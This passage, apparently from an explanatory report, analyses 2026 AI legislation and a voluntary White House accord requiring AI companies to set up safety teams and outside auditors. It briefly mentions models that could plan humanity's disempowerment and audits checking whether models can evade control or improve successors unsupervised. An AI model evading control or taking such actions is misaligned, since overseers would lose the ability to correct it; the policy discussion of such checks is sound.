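| EU rules on systemic risk | Presumed | Presumed | Only if the Commission designates it |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | No |
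| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | No | No |

The order covers every version of the model but requires nothing of the company. The 2025 statement does not apply to any version, because the model does not outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

The permanent ban is open to dispute because someone would have to decide what counts as a domain. If the new department tested a model in 20 domains and it exceeded people in 11, the model would be illegal because 11 is more than half. If the department instead split project management into three domains, and the model did badly in all three, it would lead in exactly half of the 22 domains and be legal under this test. The ban would also apply if the model could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, which evaluators would have to judge separately.

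Computing thresholds are cruder, as Oldenburg and Papyshev complain, but before training starts, a company can calculate how much computing it will use. Nobody can measure whether a model exceeds people in most domains until it has been built, which is too late for a ban on development. This is presumably why Sanders and Casar added precursor characteristics and a pause based on computing.

The thresholds also become less effective as engineers find better methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, in less than four years a company could match the largest model in the example with one-fiftieth of the computing. The new model would be just as dangerous, but neither state law would cover it. A definition based on ability still would, so a legislature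 has good reason to combine one with a computing threshold, as the EU partly does.

### The White House Accord

On the same day as the renaming order, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of promises by the companies to the government. According to Stanciuc, the company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord is separate from the order (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance presented the accord as an example of the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

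On 3 December, the White House gave the six companies until 31 December 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. SpaceX, which acquired xAI, is now responsible for Musk's part. A company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but the accord itself imposes no fine.

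The name probably had little effect on these commitments, since governments had sought similar ones before the renaming, such as the White House testing pledges of 2023. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required annual outside audits, and its text referred to artificial intelligence throughout. The background of Clayton, who leads the task force, may explain the form of the commitments better than the name does. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices company accounts, and "internal controls" and "external auditor" are terms from company accounting.

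Fear of superintelligence, in the older sense of the word, may have mattered more. The accord followed the employees' letter, Amodei's call for a slowdown and the Sanders bill, all within about two months. The administration opposed regulation, so it had reason to offer something milder, and companies that had publicly asked for limits could hardly refuse. It is therefore plausible that this fear influenced the accord, though the White House might also have wanted audits because of ordinary security failures.

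The January standards will provide better evidence. If they require auditors to check whether models can evade control or improve their successors without supervision, the older idea of superintelligence will have influenced what companies must examine. Standards limited to passwords, record-keeping and theft of company secrets would suit almost any software business, so they would not show that the president's label for the products had any effect.
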